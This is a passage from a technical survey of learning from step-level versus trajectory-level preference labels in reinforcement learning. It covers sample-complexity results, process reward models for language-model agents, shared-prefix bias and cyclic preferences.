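With a fixed gap, small errors in the fit don't change the policy. In the two-decision task, "wait" is worth 0.8 more than "take", so the agent still waits if the fitted difference is 0.5 or 1.1. Only an error of more than 0.8 in the wrong direction changes its choice. The average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and so does the bound on the probability of an error that large. If ε is 0.01, 1/ε is 100 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so the gap can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

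These rates don't show that learning from step-level labels is inherently faster, because the rate for trajectory comparisons was derived without assuming a gap. Without a strong enough gap condition, the guarantee for step-level labels is no better than the usual 1/ε². The counts are also per time step, so a task with 20 steps needs 20 times the stated number of labels.

### Why large differences in return are hard to measure

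As in the bound for linear action values, both of these guarantees require more labels where the logistic curve flattens. The number is proportional to the square of κ, the reciprocal of the curve's slope at the largest possible score difference x:

κ = 1/σ′(x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x)

| Largest score difference | κ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |

If two trajectories differ in return by 20, an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 picks the worse one about once in 485 million comparisons, so the labels look the same whether the true difference is 15 or 20. Returns can have a range of 20 in a task with 20 steps and rewards between 0 and 1.

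Differences between action values are often smaller. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues explain that a large advantage gap means recovering from a mistake may be difficult even under the best policy. If a wrong action lowers the achievable return by at most 2, because the agent can recover afterwards, κ is only 9.5. If one wrong turn sends a car off a cliff, the advantage range can be as large as the range of returns, and the step-level guarantee no longer benefits from a smaller range.

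The constant κ describes the worst case. A designer can avoid the flat part of the curve by comparing trajectories of similar quality or shorter segments. In the 20-step task where actions differ by 0.1, two trajectories differ in return by at most 2, so κ is about 4 for single actions and 9.5 for trajectories. Trajectory comparisons were still more efficient in that example.

### How much planning the labels already contain

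The step-level guarantee assumes that labels reflect Q*, which already includes later rewards. A learner with trajectory-level labels has to fit the rewards and then use the transitions to find the best policy. Step-level learning therefore seems to need less data partly because the labeller has already accounted for later rewards.

The theorem does not apply if the labels reflect immediate rewards or if people misjudge long-run consequences. When a simulator produces the labels, the planning requires computation. For example, averaging 25 rollouts of each of the two actions uses 50 partial trajectories for a single step-level label.

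A fairer test of how much step-level detail helps uses the same underlying rewards for two learners, but shows one the reward at every step and the other only the total. Several later papers make this comparison and then extend their results to preferences.

### When labels for whole trajectories are enough

State-action coverage can be enough to learn from trajectory-level labels, even though the lower bound based on C_sa seems to require good trajectory coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for data that all come from one policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. This condition excludes the dataset of "left, right" and "right, left", where the second choice depends on the first. A policy that chose at random at both steps would also produce "left, left" and "right, right", and comparing those two would show which direction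 is better.

Their method for numerical totals is simple:

1. Split the dataset in half.
2. Find the step rewards whose sums best match the totals in the first half.
3. Use the fitted function to fill in the missing rewards in the second half.
4. Run any ordinary offline reinforcement-learning algorithm on the result.

For tasks with H steps and returns between 0 and 1, the extra error is at most of order H^(3/2) × √(C_sa/n), where n is the number of trajectories. This bound requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, and its simple version also requires good coverage of every policy the algorithm might return. Jia and colleagues extend the result to trajectory comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and improve the known guarantees for DPO in the same way.

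The improvement over the older bounds depends on trajectories sharing states. If the state is the entire history, as when a language model's state is all the text so far, the last state and action identify the whole trajectory. C_sa then equals C_traj, and the improvement disappears.

Jia and colleagues also prove that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward doesn't change which policies are best, whereas using a Q-function can. Suppose "take" earned 2.5 in an undiscounted version of the two-decision task, making it better than "wait, then good", which returns 2. For a policy that always chooses "good" in s1, Q is 2 for "wait" and 2 for "good". An agent that treats these values as rewards counts the final reward twice and gets 4 for "wait, then good", so it wrongly prefers waiting to "take".

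*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyzes how much more data is needed when only trajectory totals are observed, not step rewards. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and good state-action coverage, about H⁴/ε² trajectories are necessary and sufficient, while the known lower bound when step rewards are observed is H³/ε². The extra factor of H appears even in a task with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so it comes from the labels and not from the difficulty of exploring. The setting allows labels so noisy that a trajectory with a return of H/2 could get a score of 0 or H depending on a coin toss.

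Step rewards reduce the number of trajectories needed by up to a factor of H, but these bounds give no reason to expect a saving in labels. A dataset of H³/ε² trajectories with a reward at every step contains H⁴/ε² rewards, the same order as the number of totals needed by the learner that gets only trajectory totals.

Ren and Xie use data from a single policy. Because their algorithm is pessimistic, the data only need to cover the best policy well. They also assume that the candidate reward and value functions include the true ones, and that applying the Bellman equation to a candidate gives a function they can still represent. Their result for trajectory comparisons depends on H and C_sa in the same way, apart from constants that describe the preference model over returns from 0 to H. Those constants matter in long tasks because returns can span a wide range, and the logistic curve flattens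 at the extremes.

### Learning from totals while exploring

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner collect new trajectories while it learns. Their algorithm needs about C_cov H³/ε² trajectories, where C_cov measures how well the best possible dataset could cover all the policies under consideration. This is within about a factor of H of the number needed by a comparable algorithm that receives step rewards. The bound holds for returns between 0 and 1, under conditions on the candidate functions similar to those of Ren and Xie.

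The algorithm fits the rewards and the Q-function together and favours optimistic estimates, so it tries promising but uncertain actions. Chen and colleagues describe a case where an agent that fits the reward first and explores afterwards never finds a good policy, because errors in the reward model trap it in a region that provides no useful data.

When the labels are preferences, the learner compares each exploratory trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, and the number of trajectories needed is of the same order. When the labels are numerical totals and transitions are not random, a simpler version fits only a Q-function, without a separate reward model. It replaces each reward with Q(s, a) minus the highest Q-value in the next state, much as Inverse Preference Learning does.

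| Result | Labels | Amount needed for an error of ε | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | trajectory comparisons | κ² C_traj/ε² or fewer | fixed dataset, known transitions |
| Zhan and colleagues | action comparisons | proportional to 1/ε per time step | labels follow Q*, fixed gap |
| Jia and colleagues | totals | H³ C_sa/ε² | data from one policy, returns up to 1 |
| Ren and Xie | totals | H⁴ C_sa/ε² | data from one policy, returns up to H |
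| Chen and colleagues | totals | H³ C_cov/ε² | new data during learning, returns up to 1 |

The table omits constants, logarithms and the complexity of the candidate functions. The powers of H are not directly comparable because the papers scale returns differently.

### Where step-level information makes an exponential difference

Trajectory-level labels sometimes require far more data than step-level labels, even when data collection is well designed. Chen and colleagues construct a task with only two steps, known transitions and rewards that depend on d unknown parameters. About d²/ε² trajectories are enough if the learner sees the reward at each step, but the number grows exponentially in d if it sees only the total. This is because the reward at each step has a structure that makes it easy to learn, while the sum of two such rewards does not. C_cov must also be exponentially large in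 this task, since otherwise their own algorithm would solve it efficiently.

Ren and Xie give another example, in which a trajectory earns a reward of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose each step offers two actions, only one of which succeeds, and the data come from choosing between them at random. Then, on average, only one trajectory in 2^H earns a 1. All the others get the same label, whether they failed once or at every step. They prove that any offline learner may need a number of trajectories proportional to 2^H. Step-level labels that follow Q* avoid this problem. The right action has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0, so an annotator with β = 1 picks the right one 73% of the time at every step.

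### Asking only when the answer matters

A learner that chooses which comparisons to request can avoid using labels on states where the best action is already clear. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm that retains every preference function that is consistent with the answers so far. In each new state, it finds the best action according to each of these functions. If they all agree, it takes that action without asking. Otherwise, it selects two of the candidate actions, asks an expert to compare them and removes any functions that no longer fit. It picks candidates at random at first, then favours the ones that look better once its estimated losses reach a threshold.

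For single decisions repeated over T rounds, the total loss relative to the best actions is at most of order min(√T, d/Δ), and the number of questions is at most of order min(T, d²/Δ²), omitting logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions. Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other, and d is the eluder dimension, which measures how many surprises a learner can encounter before it can reliably predict the values of a function from a given class. Halving the gap can quadruple the number of questions. The algorithm doesn't need to know Δ in advance. Sekhari and colleagues prove that the dependence on Δ is essentially the best possible for algorithms with the usual √T guarantee.

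For tasks with H steps, a separate copy is run for each step, which multiplies both bounds by H. The labels follow the action values of the expert's own policy, so the learner can outperform the expert. In the two-decision task, labels from an expert who acts at random favour "take", so the learner's return is 1, slightly better than the expert's 0.95 but well below the optimal 1.8.

Asking for preferences during learning requires an expert to be available throughout. The reward-agnostic method of Zhan and colleagues gathers all its trajectories first, then sends the pairs for labelling in one batch. It chooses pairs of policies whose expected features differ in directions that earlier pairs covered poorly, and runs each policy once to get a pair of trajectories. After the labels arrive, it fits the rewards and computes a policy. The designer can reuse the trajectories for other goals, as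 long as the rewards depend on the same features.

With d features, the method needs about κ²d²/ε² labels, regardless of the number of states and actions. An earlier method needed as many labels as trajectories, a number that grew with |S|²|A|d, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features and κ = 9.5, κ²d² is about 36,000 and |S|²|A|d is 200 million. The learner still has to explore the environment, but people don't have to label everything it does.

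Zhan and colleagues also give a version for step-level comparisons. It runs one policy to reach a state and draws an action there from each of two policies, and an annotator later labels which action is better. In this version, κ depends on the range of advantages instead of the range of returns. The labels again have to follow Q*, so the annotator still has to do the planning.

### Finding the best action with partial trajectories

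A learner can also turn trajectory comparisons into judgements about single actions. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, do this with an algorithm called BSAD, which works backwards from the last step of the task:

1. Explore until the agent reaches a state at the current step.
2. Choose two actions to compare in that state.
3. Collect a batch of M partial trajectories for each action, following the best policy found so far for the later steps.
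4. Ask an annotator which batch has the higher average return.
5. Repeat until one action in each state has reliably beaten all the others, then move one step earlier.

Because the later steps already have their best actions, the comparisons follow Q*. The annotator sees what happened after each action and judges the results without having to predict them.

Zhang and colleagues use batches because comparing single outcomes can rank actions wrongly, as in the earlier rollout example with a risky and a safe action.

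BSAD finds the exact optimal policy with probability 1 − δ after a number of trajectories of order

H³ |S| |A|³ M log(1/δ) / (Δ̄ p)²

where Δ̄ is how far above 50% the best action's chance of winning a batch comparison is, and p is the highest chance of reaching the state that is hardest to reach. The annotator answers one question for every 2M trajectories collected for comparison. The logarithm means that extra certainty is cheap, so trajectory comparisons can also benefit from a gap between actions. However, the guarantee assumes that annotators always identify the batch with the higher average. The factors |S| and |A|³ also limit it to small tasks, since doubling the number of actions multiplies the bound by eight.

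### Time and consistency per label

The number of labels matters less than the time they take. Jia and colleagues describe step-by-step feedback as expensive to collect but do not measure the expense. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. In Gao and colleagues' social-simulation study, engineers took about 80 seconds per step-level pair, assuming a 40-hour work week and including time spent running the simulation. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show which format is faster.

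An annotator who has read one trajectory can judge several of its steps, so step-level labels take little time when most of the work is understanding the situation. They take longer when every comparison requires a new forecast. In the 20-step task, step-level comparisons needed 32,000 labels and trajectory comparisons needed 1,700, so each step-level label would have to be about 19 times as fast to make as a trajectory label to save time overall.

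Annotators' consistency, β, matters as much as their speed. The number of labels needed grows roughly with 1/β² when differences are small, so comparing trajectories can quickly lose its advantage if annotators find long ones confusing. In the same task, the two formats need equal numbers of labels if β is 1 for single steps and about 0.22 for whole trajectories. A designer can estimate both values of β in a pilot study by having annotators compare steps and trajectories whose returns are already known.

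## Comparing reasoning steps and agent turns in language models

When a language model solves problems with checkable answers, a computer can label each step by finishing the solution from there many times and counting the correct answers. No annotator has to predict what follows a step, and most of the computation goes into generating the extra text.

The state is the text so far, including the problem, the model's output and any tool results. An action is the next reasoning step or the next agent turn, such as a search query or a click. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward and γ = 1, Q^π(s, a) is the probability that the current model finishes correctly after taking step a in state s.

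Adding a given reasoning step to a text always produces the same longer text, so the value of the step equals the value of the longer text, Q(s, a) = V(s′). A model that scores unfinished solutions can therefore score steps too. Researchers usually call such a model a process reward model, although many of these models estimate values rather than immediate rewards.

### From an unfinished solution to a trained scorer

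*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer for a team of language-model agents that take turns. For mathematics problems, a Reader restates the question, a Planner proposes a method, a Solver carries it out and a Verifier gives the final answer. All four are copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Each message counts as one action.

In one example, a fundraiser sold 48 tickets, at $35 for standard and $60 for VIP, and took in $2,230. The question is how much more revenue came from VIP tickets than from standard ones. One branch subtracts standard revenue from VIP revenue and gets the right answer, $410. Another finds the same number of each ticket type but calculates the extra revenue from the higher VIP price, and gets $550. Messages that branch from the same unfinished solution are siblings, and a pair of siblings is a step-level comparison.

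The training procedure works as follows:

1. From an unfinished solution, sample up to three candidates for the next message.
2. Continue to a final answer, and score it +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
3. Add the result to the record of every message along the path, and repeat until the problem has had 40 simulations. The value of a message is the average result of the simulations that passed through it.
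4. Pair siblings with different values, marking the higher one as preferred. Keep at most eight pairs per problem.
5. Train a language model with a single numerical output on these pairs, using the pairwise loss with β = 1.

If 9 of 12 simulations through one message end correctly, that message's value is (9 − 3)/12 = 0.5. If 4 of 10 simulations through its sibling end correctly, the sibling's value is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, so the first message is preferred.

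A tree search guides the simulations, choosing which branch to continue based on each branch's average result plus a bonus for rarely tried branches. Because the search returns more often to successful branches, the values reflect a somewhat better continuation policy than the agents' own.

The labels are also noisy. If the search spreads 40 simulations evenly over three candidates per message, each first message gets about 13, each second message about four, and each third message one or two. If two first messages lead to correct answers 60% and 50% of the time, and each gets 13 simulations, about 28% of the labels comparing them would be wrong.

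At least the noise does not favour the wrong action. Comparing single rollouts can rank actions incorrectly when returns vary widely, but not when there are only two possible outcomes. If one step succeeds with probability p and another with probability q, the odds that the first wins a comparison, ignoring ties, are p(1 − q) to q(1 − p). The logarithm of these odds is

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)]

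so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with each step's log-odds of success as its score. A step that succeeds 75% of the time beats one that succeeds 40% of the time in 82% of untied comparisons. Yazdani and colleagues compare averages instead, and always prefer the higher one. This makes the labels more reliable but, as in DFA's control experiments, the fitted scores then reflect the order of the options better than the gaps between them.

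### What the step scorer added

Yazdani and colleagues tested the scorer on school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and logic puzzles (LogiQA). A tree search with ten simulations used the scorer to decide which branches to continue. For comparison, they trained an outcome scorer on the same simulations, but only on complete solutions. A third version used the probability that the agents themselves gave to each message. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

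| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own probabilities | 62.5 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 36.5 |
| Outcome scorer, 1.5 billion parameters | 66.8 | 45.3 | 66.2 | 40.2 |
| Step scorer, 1.5 billion | 69.8 | 47.3 | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| Outcome scorer, 7 billion | 68.4 | 46.2 | 67.1 | 41.4 |
| Step scorer, 7 billion | 82.9 | 51.8 | 75.2 | 45.5 |

The step scorer did better than the outcome scorer at both sizes. The larger outcome scorer improved on the smaller one by less than two points on every benchmark, which suggests that a larger scorer's extra knowledge, relative to the 1.5-billion-parameter agents, helps little on its own.

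The advantage was smaller when the scorer only had to choose among finished answers. With five independent solutions and a weighted vote, the smaller step scorer did no better than the outcome scorer on any benchmark, and the larger one led by 1.2 to 4.1 points. Step values are therefore most useful when the system can act on them before the solution is finished. Search did not fully make up for the agents' small size. On LogiQA, a 24-billion-parameter model scored higher, at 56.4, by answering directly.

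The scorer also needed the whole state, meaning all earlier messages, although each agent receives only some of them. Restricting the scorer to the messages that the acting agent receives lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 5.5 points.

Sibling pairs do not determine the offset of each unfinished solution, so the network has to get the levels of the scores right by generalising. Tree search relies on these levels because it passes scores from different branches back to a common ancestor. A simpler search that keeps the three highest-scoring unfinished solutions also relies on them. The levels seem to have been good enough in practice, since keeping three solutions instead of one raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.4% to 77.5%, although it also took 2.5 times as many agent calls.

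### Regression on action values

Another option is to fit the estimated values directly. *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that shop on a simulated website (WebShop), run science experiments in a text-based world (SciWorld) and do household tasks described in text (ALFWorld). A language model trained on expert demonstrations explores each task and builds a tree of attempts. To save computation, the search branches only in the first few steps and stops expanding branches that end with zero reward.

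The tree's values come from the Bellman equation for Q*, with the maximum taken only over the actions the agent tried. A second language model, QNet, learns these values by minimising squared error. At test time, the agent samples several actions at each step and takes the one with the highest QNet value.

Taking the maximum over continuations gives values closer to Q* than to Q^π. If one continuation of a step succeeds and another fails, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The higher value is appropriate if the agent can find the successful continuation again, and QNet's guidance makes that more likely. But the maximum also tends to give higher values to steps that the agent explored more thoroughly. If each continuation has a 20% chance of success, a step with one explored continuation has an expected value of 0.2, while a step with five has an expected value of 0.67.

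QLASS outperformed both training on trajectory comparisons and a method that sampled six complete attempts and kept the best according to the true reward:

| Method | WebShop | SciWorld, new tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of experts | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of six attempts | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| Trajectory comparisons (ETO) | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

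Lin and colleagues did not test a pairwise loss, but Yazdani and colleagues compared one with regression. The pairwise version was more accurate on all four benchmarks at both sizes, by 0.3 to 9.6 points. They argue that a pairwise loss suits search because search mainly has to rank candidates. However, the pairwise version learned from siblings at the top and bottom of each ranking, while the regression version learned from complete paths, so the loss may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Regression still has the advantage of fitting a level for each state, which sibling pairs cannot provide.

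### Training the policy on step pairs

Step pairs can also train the language model itself. Step-DPO, a 2024 method for mathematical reasoning, finds the first wrong step in a solution and obtains a correct step to replace it. It then applies the DPO loss to those two steps, conditioned on the correct steps before them. The loss excludes any text that follows.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, combine comparisons of three sizes to train agents. They start with a model that imitates successful demonstrations by GPT-4o, and use it to generate worse alternatives:

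- A trajectory pair contains a complete demonstration and a complete attempt by the model that earned less reward.
- A step pair starts partway through a demonstration. It compares everything the demonstrator did from that point with everything the model did instead.
- A group pair compares two short sequences of actions of the same length from the same starting point, such as the moves needed to clean an apple.

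The step pairs differ from those in Step-DPO because the loss includes all the later actions. Each pair therefore compares two partial trajectories with a shared beginning, and the later actions may be responsible for the difference in outcome.

Hierarchical preference learning (HPL) trains on the sum of an imitation loss and a DPO loss for each kind of pair. It estimates each group's value by averaging the results of five rollouts that start where the group ends. Training begins with pairs of short groups that differ greatly in value, then adds longer groups and pairs that are closer in value.

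Gao and colleagues compared HPL with two 2024 methods: ETO, which uses trajectory pairs, and IPR, which uses step pairs. The scores are averages over ALFWorld, WebShop and a database-query task, with three training runs for each method:

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| Trajectory pairs (ETO) | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Step pairs (IPR) | 55.5 | 63.8 |
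| HPL, groups of three actions | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Step pairs beat trajectory pairs by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs. They also took much more computation to generate. On ALFWorld, ETO's data took about 30,000 model calls and just over an hour, while IPR's step data took about 750,000 calls and more than six hours. HPL's group data took around 200,000 calls.

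Removing any of the three DPO losses from HPL lowered its scores, and removing the group loss lowered them most. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.8 with the full method and 65.3 in the same test when it trained with all three losses but without progressing from easy to hard. This 2.5-point gain from training order was larger than the 1.5-point gap between the unordered version and IPR. For the smaller model, the additional comparisons contributed more than the order.

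Gao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for groups. Several groups fit into each trajectory, which reduces random error, and ignoring what happens after a group of k actions adds a bias of at most

2βR_max γ^k / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest reward. This bound says little about their own tasks. With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.3, as in their experiments, keeping the bias below 0.1 would require groups of 637 actions. Their tasks last at most 30 turns. The proof also treats groups from the same trajectory as independent, although each group starts where the previous one ended. The case for groups therefore rests on the experiments.

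### Why the compared steps must share a prefix

The text before a step is its prefix. In the following example, two unfinished solutions have the same length, and each has two possible next steps that the model chooses equally often:

| Prefix | Next step | Chance of success | Relative to its own prefix | Relative to all four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | A | 90% | +10 points | +35 points |
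| Promising | B | 70% | −10 points | +15 points |
| Unpromising | C | 40% | +10 points | −15 points |
| Unpromising | D | 20% | −10 points | −35 points |

As with D3PO's noisy images, a direct comparison favours B over C only because B follows a better prefix. Training the policy on this pair would make B more likely and C less likely, when B should become less likely after its prefix and C more likely after its own. The social-simulation dataset avoids this problem because its annotators chose among candidates for the same decision.

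Comparisons across prefixes can still help a scorer that estimates action values, because they supply the offsets between prefixes that sibling pairs lack. However, the difference between B and C is not evidence about the quality of the steps.

*Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mistake in extensions of GRPO, a widely used method for training reasoning models. GRPO generates several responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. This estimates the advantage of a whole response correctly, because all the responses start from the same prompt. Some extensions apply the same calculation to each step after the first, even though the responses have diverged by then.

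The direct remedy is to generate more continuations from every intermediate state. With N trajectories of T steps, this takes N(N − 1)T extra continuations, or 1,680 for eight trajectories of 30 steps.

Yao and colleagues reuse states that different trajectories happen to reach. Their method, GRAFT, joins the trajectories into a graph with states as points and actions as arrows between them. It treats two states as the same if the environment's descriptions match exactly or, for free text, if a language model represents them in a sufficiently similar way. It then works backwards from the final rewards to give each state the average discounted value of the states that followed it. In its simplest form, the advantage of a step is

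A(s, a) = γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose one shopping agent reaches a product page through a search and then buys the right item, while another reaches the same page through a menu and buys the wrong one. With γ = 1, the page and all earlier states have a value of 0.5. The search and the menu steps therefore get an advantage of zero, while the right purchase gets +0.5 and the wrong one gets −0.5. GRPO would instead reward every step of the first attempt and penalise every step of the second.

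The full method also takes into account the advantages of later steps, then rescales the results among actions from the same state. It trained agents that completed more tasks than earlier methods did:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO (groups matching states) | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
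| GraphGPO (an earlier graph method) | 92.7% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| GRAFT | 97.4% | 98.4% | 82.3% | 82.8% |

The improvement over GraphGPO was smaller for agents that answer questions by searching for information. With the larger model, the score was 48.6%, compared with 48.0% for GraphGPO. Building the graph and calculating advantages took only 0.43% of training time.

GRAFT uses numerical advantages instead of pairwise labels, but one of its tests supports comparing actions from the same state. In a simplified version of GRAFT, removing the rescaling step lowered the success rate on ALFWorld from 96.1% to 71.3%, slightly below GRPO. Rescaling preserves the order of actions from the same state but removes much of the information about how large their advantages are, so the order seems to have been more useful for training than the raw advantages.

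Merging states can bring back some of the bias that the shared prefix was meant to remove. A language model's next action depends on its whole conversation history, so two agents on the same web page may have different chances of success. For example, an agent that has already ruled out several products is in a better position than one that has just arrived.

### Intermediate values from judgements of whole responses

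Ordinary preference data compare complete responses, which usually share only the prompt. Such data can in principle determine the value of every token under the token-level interpretation of DPO. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) obtains intermediate values by changing how a reward model is trained.

A standard reward model reads a response and outputs a score after every token, but training uses only the last score. Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), adds two penalties to the pairwise loss for each response:

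0.1 Σ (r_k − r_{k+1})² + 0.01 Σ (r_k − r_K)²

Here r_k is the score after token k and r_K is the final score. The first penalty pulls each score towards the next one and the second pulls it towards the final one. Training treats the later scores as fixed targets, so the penalties don't distort them directly.

The best prediction of a varying quantity under squared error is its average. If half of the continuations of a prefix end with a score of 2 and half with 0, the second penalty is lowest when the prefix scores 1. The intermediate scores therefore approximate state values, assuming that the text continues as it does in the training data. The change in score when a token is added estimates how much that token helped or hurt.

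Nikulkov tested whether the scores halfway through two responses could predict which complete response people preferred. For a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 60.1% with standard training to 88.9% with TCRM. Accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same, at 93.5% and 93.6%. But the penalties have to be weak. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model that used only the second penalty, raising the penalty's weight to 1 reduced accuracy on complete responses from 92.6% to 72.8%.

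Finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution was harder. On ProcessBench, a test of this ability, an 8-billion-parameter TCRM model trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9 out of 100. The best comparable method without step labels scored 43.2, while a 72-billion-parameter model trained with step labels scored 78.3. Some of that model's advantage may come from its size rather than the step labels, since it is nine times as large as the TCRM model.

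Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, learn action values from preferences without a separate reward model. They keep the original language model unchanged and train a small guidance model to adjust its choice of tokens:

1. Generate part of a response with the current guidance, stopping at a random point.
2. Complete it once by always choosing the original model's most likely token. This is the reference completion.
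3. Complete it several more times by sampling from the original model.
4. Ask a judge whether each sampled completion is better than the reference completion.
5. Train the guidance model to predict the answers, and repeat.

Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the log-odds that a completion beats the reference equal the difference between their rewards. If D is this difference and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the soft-optimal action value is

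Q*(s, a) = r_ref + λ log E[exp(D/λ)]

The average is over the original model's completions after action a. The reference completion's reward, r_ref, is the same for every action in the state, so it doesn't affect which token to choose.

In practice, PITA learns only the average probability of beating the reference and uses that probability's log-odds in place of the average in the formula. This can undervalue steps with uncertain outcomes. If half of the completions after a step have D = 2 and half have D = −2, the exact formula with λ = 1 gives a value 1.3 above r_ref. The average probability of winning is 50%, so the approximation gives 0.

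On GSM8K, PITA raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 69.1% to 77.1%, close to the 78.4% of a similar method that used the true rewards. A version that first fitted a reward model to preferences reached 67.2%. This is worse than no guidance, so that reward model was probably a weak baseline.

PITA did even better on a planning task. The model receives a set of paths that branch from one point and has to name the one that leads to a given endpoint. With five paths, the original model was right 19.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. DPO reduced this to 0%, while PITA reached 99.7%. The first choice determines the result, so comparing completions from different points helps identify which decision matters.

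PITA collects new comparisons from the middle of responses, so it does not show that comparisons of independent responses are enough. TCRM comes closer, since its training pairs share only the prompt. But when the state is the whole text so far, good coverage of states requires good coverage of complete responses. TCRM therefore relies on the network to generalise across similar prefixes that are never exactly the same. Together, the two methods suggest that useful intermediate values can be learned without people labelling individual steps. Branching from a shared prefix still provides more direct evidence about a particular choice.

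### Outdated values and wrong steps with right answers

As in the two-decision task, training can make old labels wrong by changing how the model continues. For example, a label that ranks trial and error above algebra may become wrong once the model gets better at algebra. HPL can have this problem because it collects all its comparisons before preference training begins. GRAFT calculates new values from each batch of trajectories, which requires continued access to the environment.

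Old values can remain useful after the model changes. Yazdani and colleagues trained a scorer on Qwen's simulations and used it, without retraining, to guide agents based on Llama 3.2. It still beat the outcome scorer of the same size by 4.0 to 8.0 points. Nikulkov also used a fixed TCRM model to supply the state values during reinforcement learning, which reduced peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with little loss of quality. Neither experiment tested how far a model can change before its old step labels become harmful.

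Estimating new values takes a lot of computation. Yazdani and colleagues' search can make up to 480 agent calls for each four-agent training problem, and up to 15.5 million for the four benchmarks. Using the scorer afterwards takes only 0.16 seconds per call on their hardware, compared with 19 seconds for an agent to write a message. The initial computation is therefore easier to justify for a scorer that will guide many searches than for labels that will soon be out of date.

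More rollouts cannot solve the problem of wrong steps that lead to right answers. A Solver may make an arithmetic mistake that the Verifier corrects, or two mistakes may cancel out. On a multiple-choice question with four options, even a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A correct step can also have a low value if the model can't continue correctly from it. Nikulkov notes that expected outcomes differ from the quality of the text so far. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the mistake but partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

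An agent that only needs to finish its task can reasonably prefer the step with the higher chance of success, even if that step contains a mistake the agent will later fix. A tutor or proof checker needs to know whether the step itself is correct. Someone has to judge the step directly, because the final answer can be right even when the step is wrong.

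## Preferences that no action-value function can represent

The methods described so far assume that each action in a state has a score and that labels tend to favour the higher one. No scores can satisfy this assumption if most annotators prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. The first two majorities require Q(s, a) > Q(s, b) > Q(s, c), but the third requires Q(s, c) > Q(s, a). Changing the link function does not help, because it does not change which action in a pair should score higher.

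Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the log-odds of a comparison equal the difference in scores, so they must cancel around a loop:

[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] + [Q(s, b) − Q(s, c)] + [Q(s, c) − Q(s, a)] = 0

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if the comparisons link all the options, Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. If three actions form a loop in which each beats the next in 73% of labels, the log-odds sum to about 3, so no Bradley–Terry scores can represent these preferences.

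### What maximum likelihood returns for a cycle

Minimising the pairwise loss produces scores even when no scores can match the labels. Suppose annotators compare the three pairs equally often. At the best fit, each action's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each action wins 73% of its comparisons with one rival and 27% with the other, or half overall, so all three get the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, which is no better than guessing, and its average loss is 0.69. A model that allowed cyclic preferences could reach 0.58.

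The fitted values are the same as they would be if annotators were indifferent between the actions. But an agent that always picks *a* would lose to *c* in 73% of comparisons. To notice this, the designer has to check the predictions against the labels for each pair.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that when the compared pairs are a uniform random sample, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating the other options. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that this may fail if some pairs appear more often than others. For example, if annotators compare a with b ten times as often as each of the other two pairs, the fitted scores are about 0.42 for a, 0 for c and −0.42 for b. The agent then picks a only because of how often the designer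 asked about each pair.

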